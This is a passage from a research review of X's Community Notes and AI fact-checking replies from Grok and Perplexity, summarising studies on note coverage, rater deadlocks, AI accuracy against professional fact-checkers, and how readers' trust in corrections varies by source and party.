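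Readers also rarely see a note confirming that a post is true. About half of the posts that users asked Grok to verify were accurate, according to *Fact-check?*, but volunteers classified the post as not misleading in only 27.3% of their notes on those posts. Among all 3.1 million notes, the share was 19.6%. Contributors mainly use "not misleading" notes to argue with one another about whether a post needs a correction. A reader who sees no note therefore cannot tell whether volunteers found the post accurate, failed to agree or never looked at it.

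### Claims that are hard to check

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied which claims the system leaves uncorrected. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines, written between January 2024 and June 2025, that someone had proposed a note for, calling the post misleading. A note was published on only 155 of them, or 6.9%, which is coincidentally the same share as in NewsGuard's sample. They showed the posts, without any notes, to 382 Americans and asked how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check.

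Of the posts that respondents thought very easy to check, 9.3% had a published note, compared with 5.0% of those they thought very difficult to check. Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. Only one in 22 posts that were both believable and hard to check had a note.

The shortfall comes at the rating stage. Volunteers proposed about as many notes on difficult posts as on easy ones, but the best note on the most difficult posts received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest. Most of the gap was in "helpful" ratings, and there was no sign of extra "not helpful" ratings. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the work of evaluating these notes rather than disagree about them.

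The pattern is convincing, but laziness may not fully explain it. Notes on difficult claims contained fewer links, and raters more often called them incomplete, so some of them may have deserved less support. The difficulty scores are also noisy, since only two respondents judged each post and they often disagreed. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect of difficulty could be larger. Wack and colleagues also had an AI model check every post and found no significant evidence for another possible explanation, that the difficult claims were more often true.

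The 6.9% figure is probably a little low. Wack and colleagues could include only posts still online in August 2025, and Chuai and colleagues had found that authors deleted 17.3% of posts with published notes, compared with 9.8% of posts without them.

Together with Allen's results, this suggests that X's notes about vaccines are very reliable when they appear, but that they seldom appear, especially on the claims most likely to mislead people.

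### Why a true note can fail

Some true notes fail because too few people rate them, and the algorithm's penalty for few ratings keeps their scores low. This cause is the easiest to identify because X publishes the ratings and anyone can count them.

In other cases, raters accept the facts but disagree about whether the post needs a note. They may see the post as a joke, a prediction or an opinion, or think its readers already know the context. The public data offer some clues to this, because volunteers can write opposing notes saying that the post is not misleading, and raters can tick reasons for their verdicts, such as "argumentative or biased".

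Raters on one side may also reject the fact itself. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, gives the example of the claim that Spencer Pratt received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added the votes for one group of candidates about 60 seconds before those for the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. County records showed this, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration appointee, reviewed them and called the claim false.

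DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, including 13 that AI systems had written on their own, and none of these was published. The algorithm also held back eight notes supporting the false claim. X's own collaborative note tool also made an error when it confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown, without checking whether Pratt had really received no votes. The tool later corrected its text, and raters never approved the mistaken version.

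The notes received plenty of ratings, so lack of attention does not explain the result. The NoteTracker dashboard, which distinguishes deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings, classified nearly all of them as "No Consensus". DiResta concludes that one party's supporters can in effect veto a basic fact. That is plausible, but DiResta worked from the notes and their status histories, which do not show who rated which way.

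A researcher who compared the individual ratings with the rater factors could see whether the deadlock ran along political lines, but not why people voted as they did. Someone who rated a note on the Pratt claim "not helpful" may have believed that the count was rigged, distrusted the county's website, disliked the note's tone or wanted to keep a correction off an ally's post. The reasons that raters tick help only if the raters are candid. To separate disbelief from the other motives, X would also have to ask raters whether they accept the fact that the note states.

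### Whether silence is a fair price

Keith Coleman defends silence on disputed posts as the price of keeping readers' trust in the notes that do appear.

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1% and of left-leaning posts by 41.8%. They had expected a larger effect on left-leaning posts, because Republicans are less likely to rate notes helpful. Notes that pass the cross-partisan test can evidently discourage sharing even among the readers who seem most likely to resist them, although this comparison does not prove that cross-partisan approval is the reason.

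However, the defence applies only to notes that raters have disagreed about. When a note on a difficult vaccine claim fails because hardly anyone rated it, as happens to many notes, withholding it does not protect anyone's trust. Wack and colleagues suggest sending stalled notes to experienced raters, giving more credit for work on difficult claims and passing plausible claims that attract few ratings to professional fact-checkers. The first two changes could increase coverage without weakening the cross-partisan test.

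Deadlocked notes do involve a trade-off, and the harm can be as great as it was with the posts about Pratt's votes. A missing note may also mislead readers who are used to seeing notes on false posts, because they may take its absence as a sign that the post is true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and Slaughter and colleagues could not test for it with their data.

These studies also can't show whether publishing the 51 accurate notes would have damaged trust in the system, since they measure the effects of only the notes that passed. X could find out by showing well-sourced but deadlocked notes to a random group of users, then measuring what those users believe about the claim and how much they trust later notes.

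## AI replies that appear without any rating

Anyone who finds no note under a post can still ask an AI assistant about it, usually by tagging Grok if the post is on X. Among the posts on which Grok answered requests for verification in January and February 2026, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1%, according to *Fact-check?*. An AI reply is more likely to fail by giving a confident wrong answer than by telling readers nothing, which is how Community Notes usually fails.

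### From a tag to a public answer

A user asks Grok about a post by replying to it and tagging @grok. The model reads the question together with the post. According to X's help page, Grok determines whether to search public posts on X and the web. If it does not search, it answers from its training. The answer appears in the thread under Grok's account, and nobody has to approve or rate it.

The help page warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and advises users to verify its answers. If they follow this advice, people who tag Grok to verify a claim still have to check the reply themselves.

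Searching X gives Grok recent information, but while a rumour is spreading, many of the newest posts repeat it. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking website, points out that the posts Grok draws on can contain false claims.

Grok also follows standing instructions that its developers place before each question. xAI publishes the instructions for the @grok account, so outsiders can follow some of the changes. In July 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) reported that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject, such as Israel and the Palestinians. Willison later found that xAI had added a line to the published instructions for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

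The episode shows how much control the company has, because a one-line edit can affect every later reply. X can also change the code that scores notes, but under its rules no note appears without volunteers' ratings. The questions in the episode asked for opinions, so it does not show that Grok's fact-checks follow Musk's views.

Access to Grok has also become less even. *Fact-check?* reports that at busy times Grok now answers only X's paying subscribers, a restriction that did not apply in early 2026. Demand probably peaks during breaking news, when readers have few other sources. *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), published by SpaceXSI, which now develops Grok, lists a free plan with limited use and paid plans from $8 a month. Published notes are free to everyone who sees the post.

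### Buttons and private assistants

X also offers a quicker way to ask. In November 2024 Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, announced a gradual rollout of a "Grok button" on posts, according to Convergence India. A reader confused by a post can press the button and have Grok explain it, without writing a question or showing other people that they needed help.

Most assistants on other platforms answer in private. Bobek and colleagues give Meta AI on Instagram as an example and describe X as unusual because people can call an assistant into a public conversation. Besides Grok, users on X can call AskPerplexity, an account run by the AI search company Perplexity.

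A wrong answer given in private misleads only the person who asked, but other users cannot correct it and researchers cannot collect it. The evidence in the rest of this section comes from public replies or researchers' own tests, so it may not describe what people see when they press an "explain" button.

### What people ask and who sees the answer

Bobek and colleagues collected a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from 7 March 2025, when public tagging began, to 28 May. They used an AI model to sort the requests by purpose and had two research assistants check 500 of them. The model's labels were only moderately accurate, so the share of requests for each purpose is approximate.

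General questions, such as where a surname comes from, made up 36.6% of requests to Grok. Another 17.8% asked whether something was true, and 4.4% asked it to explain, summarize or translate particular content. People also wanted support in arguments (12.5%), jokes (9.9%), small talk and edited pictures. Requiring every AI reply to pass the cross-partisan test would therefore send volunteers many replies that have nothing to do with correcting posts.

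During the study, 76.8% of users made only one request to Grok, and 1.46% made five or more.

The median Grok reply was seen 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies. Posts in the sample with a published note averaged 4.2 million views. A few viral posts inflate that average, and many people had seen the posts before the note appeared, but a published note clearly reaches far more readers than a typical Grok reply.

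The two systems rarely cover the same post. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note, and 0.9% received a published one. The overlap was larger for posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, which allows a rough comparison with the newer data in *Fact-check?*:

| | March–May 2025 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from request to reply | 2.68 minutes | 59 seconds |
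| Posts to verify that received any note | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Posts to verify that received a published note | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts with a published note where someone asked Grok before it appeared | 85.7% | 94.3% |

The first and last figures for 2025 cover all kinds of requests. The 2026 figures leave out posts that were replies, which volunteers rarely write notes on. If those replies are included, 13.3% of posts had a note and 2.8% had a published note, so coverage may have grown less than the table suggests.

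In early 2026, the median published note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Until a note appeared, a person who asked could have an unrated answer or no answer. Almost 97% of the posts still had no published note seven months later, so waiting for one would not have helped.

AI replies also give readers less to check. A note has to include a link to a source, but only 30.4% of Grok's answers in the 2026 sample linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. X could require a source in every factual reply without asking anyone to rate the replies.

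### How often the replies match professional fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check a post, all sent between February and September 2025. In their survey experiment, AI replies to such requests changed what people believed, so it matters how often the replies are right.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both assistants assessed. On 13.6%, one labeled the claim true and the other labeled it false, so at least one was wrong. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third.

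Renault and colleagues compared the replies on 100 posts with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. Grok matched the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so the assistants were not necessarily wrong when they differed from a fact-checker.

If two fact-checkers give the same verdict on 64 of 100 posts, an assistant can match at most one of them on the other 36. Even the best possible set of answers would match each fact-checker on an average of only 82 posts (64 + 18). Grok's 54.5% should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 82%, and with the 64% that a professional scores when compared with a colleague. Grok fell about ten points short of the professionals, which is a real gap but much smaller than the 45.5 points between its score and 100%.

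The low agreement among professional fact-checkers also makes their verdicts a weaker standard of truth. Careful people can reach different verdicts when a post mixes true and false claims or concerns an event with little evidence. An assistant that agrees with fact-checkers as often as they agree with one another may share their mistakes or make different ones.

In September 2026 Renault's team revised the paper. *Fact-check?* reports that the new version uses 188 posts and that Grok matched a fact-checker on 57.9% of them, compared with 59.3% agreement between fact-checkers. The gap has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. Both versions examined replies from 2025, so the change probably reflects the larger sample of posts rather than a better model. The revision still changes the conclusion, because on this measure Grok's public replies were already close to those of professional fact-checkers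 in 2025.

These results apply to English. More than half of the requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in other languages, including Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic.

### Why the developer interface gives better answers

The February version of the paper also tested Grok through its API, which lets programmers send questions straight to a model. The API versions matched the fact-checkers more often than the public @grok account did, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

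Several things could explain this, and the comparison alone cannot separate them. A researcher using the API can state the claim in full and list the possible verdicts, while the public account has to infer the claim from a post and write a short reply. The account's instructions may also change the answer, since X designed Grok to be witty. And a model tested weeks later can draw on articles that did not exist when the user asked.

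Companies have used the same distinction to dispute unfavourable results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested several chatbots on social media posts and found errors. OpenAI replied that testing through an API did not reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience. It also said it mattered that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images or videos. Google objected that the test had used outdated models through a developer channel. X did not respond.

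The objections are reasonable, but they apply just as much to good results. A high score through the API does not show that people on X get equally good answers. Researchers can find that out only by collecting the replies users received there.

### One video and 312 answers

An average accuracy score can hide how much the answers to a single question vary. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a June 2025 case study from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, follows an AI-generated video of a ruined airport that its uploader presented as real footage from Tel Aviv. The post got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times.

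Grok's first answer to the uploader correctly called the video "likely fabricated". Later answers varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Before a note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said the damage was real but at a different airport. Some replies described text in the footage as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Others cited a real missile attack on Tel Aviv's airport the month before.

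Grok writes each reply from scratch, so chance or small differences in wording or search results can change the verdict. About two thirds of the replies did not confirm the damage, but each user saw mainly their own reply, so those who received a confirmation could not tell that it was in the minority.

Grok also drew a wrong conclusion from accurate news reports. When users asked about a second AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited reporting from CBS News, CNN and others and concluded that the footage appeared real. Those outlets had reported on the actual conflict, but their coverage did not establish that this video was genuine.

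The earliest known screenshot of a Community Note on the airport video dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok began citing the note one minute later. It used the volunteers' note as evidence in 67 replies that called the video inauthentic, although a few replies still described the footage as real.

Grok was erratic on some subjects, but it consistently answered that it could not verify a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about this claim.

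Contradictory answers continued into 2026. In the sample for *Fact-check?*, Grok called 233 posts true for one user and false for another. At most 4,530 posts in the sample had more than one true-or-false answer, so Grok contradicted itself on at least one in twenty of those. In some cases, it may have changed its verdict because new evidence had emerged.

### What has changed since 2025

Grok answers faster than it did in 2025 and may also be more accurate, but the newer evidence on accuracy is indirect. For *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren had a Perplexity model with web search judge 600 of the requests from early 2026 without seeing Grok's replies. Among the claims it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts.

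The newer figures are much higher than the 52.6% agreement between the two assistants in 2025, but they aren't directly comparable. They leave out posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict, and mixed verdicts account for many disagreements. Wack and Warren also caution that two models can agree because both have made the same mistake.

In the 2026 sample, about 800 posts had both a published note calling the post misleading and a true-or-false verdict from Grok. Grok called 152 of these posts true, roughly a fifth. Some of those verdicts are compatible with the notes. According to an AI model that classified the notes on the 152 posts, 37.4% did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, missing context or a smaller error, while 57.3% called the central claim false. By this rough calculation, Grok directly contradicted the published note on about one in nine of the 800 posts.

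If published notes are usually right, Grok was usually wrong in those cases. But Grok had nearly always answered before the note appeared, and posts that get a published note are few and unusual.

Grok is still weak on breaking news. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists confident errors about American strikes on Iran, the attack at Bondi Beach and Alex Pretti's killing, and notes that X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok. Mantzarlis advises against relying on a single answer about a fast-moving story, but thinks Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many posts and may improve over time.

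The direct comparison with professional fact-checkers uses Grok replies from 2025, so it probably understates Grok's accuracy in late 2026. A better model should make fewer mistakes like misreading the text in a video, but it will help less in the first hour after an event, when the evidence needed to settle a claim may not exist yet.

Bobek and colleagues suggest that platforms should tell readers more clearly how uncertain an AI reply is. The model's own confidence would be a poor guide to that uncertainty. In 2026, Lenz, a company that publishes research on AI verification, tested five models with web search. The models gave 76% of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, but high confidence did not reliably predict agreement from the other models.

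### Reliance on other people's checking

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what helps a model judge a claim correctly. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. Each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

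Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* measured success with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each of the six labels equal weight. Models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and those with added reasoning gained only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved OpenAI's models, but Google's models often failed to find useful sources. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best combination reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without them.

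The low scores make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, since choosing "half true" instead of "mostly true" counts as an error. The models also predate those in use in late 2026, and Grok was not among them. For the high score, the models had summaries from articles in which PolitiFact had already checked such claims, so they mostly had to find and repeat a professional's conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pass on good checking, but not that it can check a new claim itself.

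Grok's replies during the 2026 war in Iran fit this pattern. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. The number rose from three the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on its second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some users claimed that genuine footage of the strike came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated Factnameh's findings to people who asked.

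ASL19 describes Factnameh as its own project, and it counted only Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh. The figures therefore show that Grok used professional fact-checking, but not how often its wartime answers were right. Grok also failed to recognize some manipulated images and videos.

Grok can cite only fact-checks that exist and that it can retrieve. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Community Notes rarely arrive in time for Grok to use them. Of the posts in the 2026 sample that eventually got a published note, only 5.7% had one when a user first asked Grok about them.

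### Whether Grok discourages people from writing notes

AI replies could make this shortage worse if people who once wrote or requested notes now ask Grok instead. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this in a working paper that Indicator describes. They projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's public launch in March 2025 to estimate what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

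In an invented example, if volunteers wrote 100,000 notes in December, 98,000 in January and 96,000 in February, a straight trendline would predict 94,000 for March. If they wrote only 80,000 that month, the method would attribute the shortfall of 14,000 notes to Grok.

The calculation accounts for a steady decline that had already begun, but it assumes that nothing else changed in March. Three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and this one included the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, which may have produced an unusual number of posts to correct. Grok also became available to everyone at about the same time, so no group of users without it could serve as a comparison. Zhou and Hou's method can show that activity fell below its earlier path, but not, on its own, that Grok was the cause.

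Other explanations for the decline are plausible. X was already publishing a shrinking share of volunteers' notes, and the discouraging effect that *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* identified could have made the decline steeper even without Grok. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok arrived. They suspect that AI replies replace notes more than complement them, but say their data do not establish a cause.

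Bobek and colleagues looked at individual posts and found little sign that Grok was replacing Community Notes. After accounting for popularity, topic and other differences, they found that posts with more requests to Grok were not significantly less likely to receive a note request or a published note. This makes it less likely that people get an answer from Grok and then don't request or write a note on that post. It does not rule out a broader effect, in which some volunteers lose interest in Community Notes altogether.

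The total number of notes has since recovered. The public data behind *Fact-check?* contain about 1.05 million notes from 2024, 810,000 from 2025 and 877,000 from the first nine months of 2026. But AI systems have been writing notes since September 2025, and Miller and colleagues credit these systems with raising the number of published notes by 86.0%, so the recovery is not evidence that human volunteers have returned.

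If Grok does draw volunteers away, the people who ask it questions still get answers, so the harm falls mostly on other readers. Grok would also have fewer notes to use in later answers.

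## What readers trust, and how party changes it

A correct explanation helps only if readers take notice of it, whether it comes from Grok or from volunteers. Li and colleagues think people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates them. If so, readers should accept an AI-drafted note as long as people with different viewpoints have approved it. Experiments on readers can test parts of this view, but they are hard to compare because researchers have used "trust" and "effectiveness" for at least four different outcomes.

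### Four outcomes

Suppose a Republican sees a correction under a post about Spencer Pratt's votes. They might say they distrust its source (stated trust), conclude that the post is probably false anyway (belief), repost it to annoy a friend (sharing), and still think the correction was unfair to their side (perceived fairness).

People often respond to corrections from sources they say they distrust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment that Cameron Martel led in 2023 with more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false information by nearly 28% and sharing of it by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%.

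How much people trust a post is also only weakly related to how likely they are to share it. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) asked 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter both questions about a set of posts, and the answers had a correlation of 0.3.

Helpfulness ratings on Community Notes come closest to measuring perceived fairness, because raters can reject a note as "argumentative or biased", though they also judge its sources and clarity. The ratings are a poor guide to whether notes change what readers believe. In Twitter's own surveys, notes reduced agreement with the tweets about equally in both parties, even though the parties differed in how helpful they rated the notes.

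### Why readers trust crowd-written notes

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, measured stated trust and belief in the same experiment. They showed 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans, about half of whom preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. A control group saw the posts alone. The other three groups saw one kind of fact-check on every misleading post:

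- a bare flag stating that expert fact-checkers had found the post misleading;
- the same flag, but crediting community fact-checkers;
- the text of a real published note, which explained what was wrong.

Participants rated how misleading each post was. Those who saw fact-checks also rated how much they trusted them. The table puts both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns show changes relative to the control group.

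| Fact-check | Trust in the fact-check | Misleading posts: rise in perceived misleadingness | Other posts: fall in perceived misleadingness | Average of the two improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 57 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Published note | 63 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Readers trusted the notes most, apparently because the notes gave an explanation. The two flags differed only in the source they named, and readers trusted the crowd's flag slightly less than the experts' flag. These results are encouraging for AI-generated context, which can also give explanations, and they cast some doubt on the idea that readers trust notes mainly because other users endorse them.

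The "other posts" column shows a version of the implied truth effect, in which readers who had seen fact-checks on some posts became less suspicious of posts without any. This made readers' judgments more accurate in the experiment because every post without a fact-check was sound, but not all such posts on X are.

Biden supporters gave the notes an average trust score of 68, and Trump supporters gave them 58. On misleading posts that suited their own side, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden supporters but only 2.3 points among Trump supporters. Yet the same change increased how misleading Trump supporters found the posts by 4.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for Biden supporters. The margins of error on the belief figures overlap, so Trump supporters may not have changed their minds more than Biden supporters did, but their lower stated trust clearly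 did not stop them from learning.

In a follow-up with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit "misleading" warning to the notes. Trust fell by 2.6 points among Biden supporters and rose by 2.5 among Trump supporters, so average trust stayed the same.

This experiment cannot show whether cross-partisan approval makes notes more trustworthy, because it compared an explanation with a bare label and every note in it had already passed the bridging algorithm. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would have to show the same explanation with and without that approval.

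### How AI fact-checks change beliefs

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on AI fact-checks, and the results were discouraging. The researchers showed 40 political headlines, half of them false, to 2,159 Americans, and asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. ChatGPT 3.5 had checked the headlines without searching the web. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true ones, it labeled only three as true and four as false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13.

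ChatGPT's answers did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people improved it by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When it labeled a false headline "unsure", belief rose by 9.1 points, though only two headlines fell into this group. Readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that the story could well be true.

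Newer assistants can look up recent events, and the results have improved. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States. AI fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. The experiment did not compare the two directly, so the match is approximate.

Readers still seem unable to tell when an AI is wrong. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and answered from a left-leaning perspective, while the other did the same on the right. Both also consulted fact-checking sites where possible. In two experiments, a total of 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a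 chatbot about each headline and then rated their trust in the headline again. Because they rated the headlines rather than the chatbot, the ratings measure something close to belief.

When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much, 0.96 and 1.02 points. Endorsing a false headline had a smaller effect, raising trust by 0.45 and 0.27 points.

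Some of this movement may be politeness towards the researchers, because no comparison group simply rated the headlines twice. But people responded similarly to right and wrong answers, which matters for the choice between the cross-partisan test and unrated replies. If readers cannot filter out an assistant's mistakes themselves, somebody has to catch them before or soon after they appear.

### What happens when readers know the assistant's name

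The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference in these experiments. People updated their view of a headline even when they saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. But for true headlines that favoured the other side, a distant chatbot raised trust less than one that seemed fairly moderate. For false headlines, perceived distance had no significant effect.

Politics mattered much more when people could choose their chatbot. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Most moderates also chose the left-leaning one. Participants knew the chatbots only by their news sources, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News.

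Users of X also differ by party in which AI assistant they ask for fact-checks. Those who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, according to *@Grok Is This True?*, while the reverse is true of Perplexity. Both parties are more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. A Democrat and a Republican may therefore ask different assistants about the same post, and the assistants do not always agree.

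In the survey experiment, participants' reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when they knew the fact-checks came from Grok. Their reactions to Perplexity's did not split this way when it was named. This suggests that the division came from Grok's reputation and not just the content of its answers. Grok's replies on X always appear under its own account, so the results for named fact-checks are the ones that apply there. Results for unnamed AI fact-checks show how well readers could receive the text if they had no opinion of its author.

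A known track record might reduce the problem. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. People held on to the claim more if it fitted their existing beliefs, but this tendency weakened when the researchers described the system as 97% accurate. Few assistants could honestly claim that accuracy on political posts, where professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another.

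### The same fact-check from different sources

A cleaner way to study the source is to change only who readers think produced the fact-check. Horne did this in May 2023 by crediting short warning labels on false posts to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other social media users or the platform.

All four labels lowered trust in false posts. On a scale from −1 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust), the AI label lowered it by 0.16, the fact-checkers' label by 0.13, the other users' label by 0.12 and the platform's label by 0.11. None of the differences between the labels was statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons.

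The results for sharing differed slightly. The labels from AI, fact-checkers and the platform made people less willing to share false posts, but the effect of the label from other users was too small to distinguish from chance. Most people in the control group were already very unwilling to share the posts, which left little room for any label to help.

Trust in the news media mattered more than party. Among people with low trust in news organisations, the AI label had more than twice the effect of the labels from fact-checkers or other users. Among those with high trust, labels from all the sources had about the same effect. Horne found no reliable difference by political leaning. However, these labels gave only a verdict, so people had little besides the source on which to judge them.

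Two other studies used longer texts and also found that an AI label does little to weaken a text's effect on readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments changed readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and labeling them as AI-written did not weaken the effect.

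Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people in total. They presented fact-checks as written by people, written by AI, or written by people and retrieved by AI. Readers became better at telling true claims from false ones whether or not AI was involved, including readers who had no particular liking for AI. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew AI was involved.

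### Conflicting results for conservatives

Researchers disagree about whether conservatives are especially receptive to information from AI. Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher ran two experiments with a total of 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, according to CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026). A fact-check attributed to AI reduced belief in false news more than one attributed to a person, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source.

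*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) reported a more favourable result for AI. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans and analysed data from 1,209. Participants used a simulated social media feed in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from AI, Community Notes or independent fact-checkers. Hegemann measured engagement, meaning whether participants reacted to, reposted or commented on a post.

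AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most and consistently did better than fact-checkers' labels, which had no reliable effect. Community Notes labels also beat fact-checkers' labels in the main analysis, but further checks did not confirm this advantage. The effects were small, with a label reducing engagement with misleading posts by an average of 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5% to 55.7%. Engagement includes comments that attack a post, so lower engagement does not necessarily mean that fewer people believed it.

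Both sets of results may be right. Shan and colleagues measured belief, and their news stories came from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Hegemann collected data in September 2025. Hegemann also cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false news, and suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. Only Republicans took part in the experiment, so it cannot show whether Democrats would have reacted the same way.

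Research on perceived fairness gives some support to that explanation. Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a false post about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction, according to the Institute for Public Relations. Participants found a correction less credible when it defended the other party. This bias was significantly weaker when the correction was attributed to AI or a crowd, but it remained when the correction was attributed to human experts, whether alone or working with AI. Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor also found that an AI source can make people read a fact-check in a less partisan way, although it may not directly change their minds, according to the University of Florida.

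### Who people want to make the decision

People are much less keen on AI when they consider the question in the abstract. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in summer 2023 who should decide whether a post is "harmfully misleading". Their measure combined stated trust and perceived fairness with other questions about whether a group had the right to decide. Participants had to imagine disagreeing with the decision, since a fair process should be acceptable even to people who dislike the result.

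On a seven-point scale, a panel of three subject experts scored 4.17, three ordinary people from a politically balanced pool scored about 3.61, and a computer algorithm scored about 2.97. A balanced group of 30 people who had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case scored 4.15, about the same as the experts. Increasing the group to 3,000 made no difference. Republicans preferred the best groups of ordinary people to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

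These results suggest that a politically mixed crowd can earn acceptance from people who disagree with it, but Community Notes differs from the group that scored best in this study. Its volunteers do not have to pass a knowledge test, and most rate notes without discussing them. The algorithm's low score does not mean that people will ignore AI explanations. Participants here judged an unspecified program that had overruled them, while those in the other experiments read a particular text, often with reasons they could weigh.

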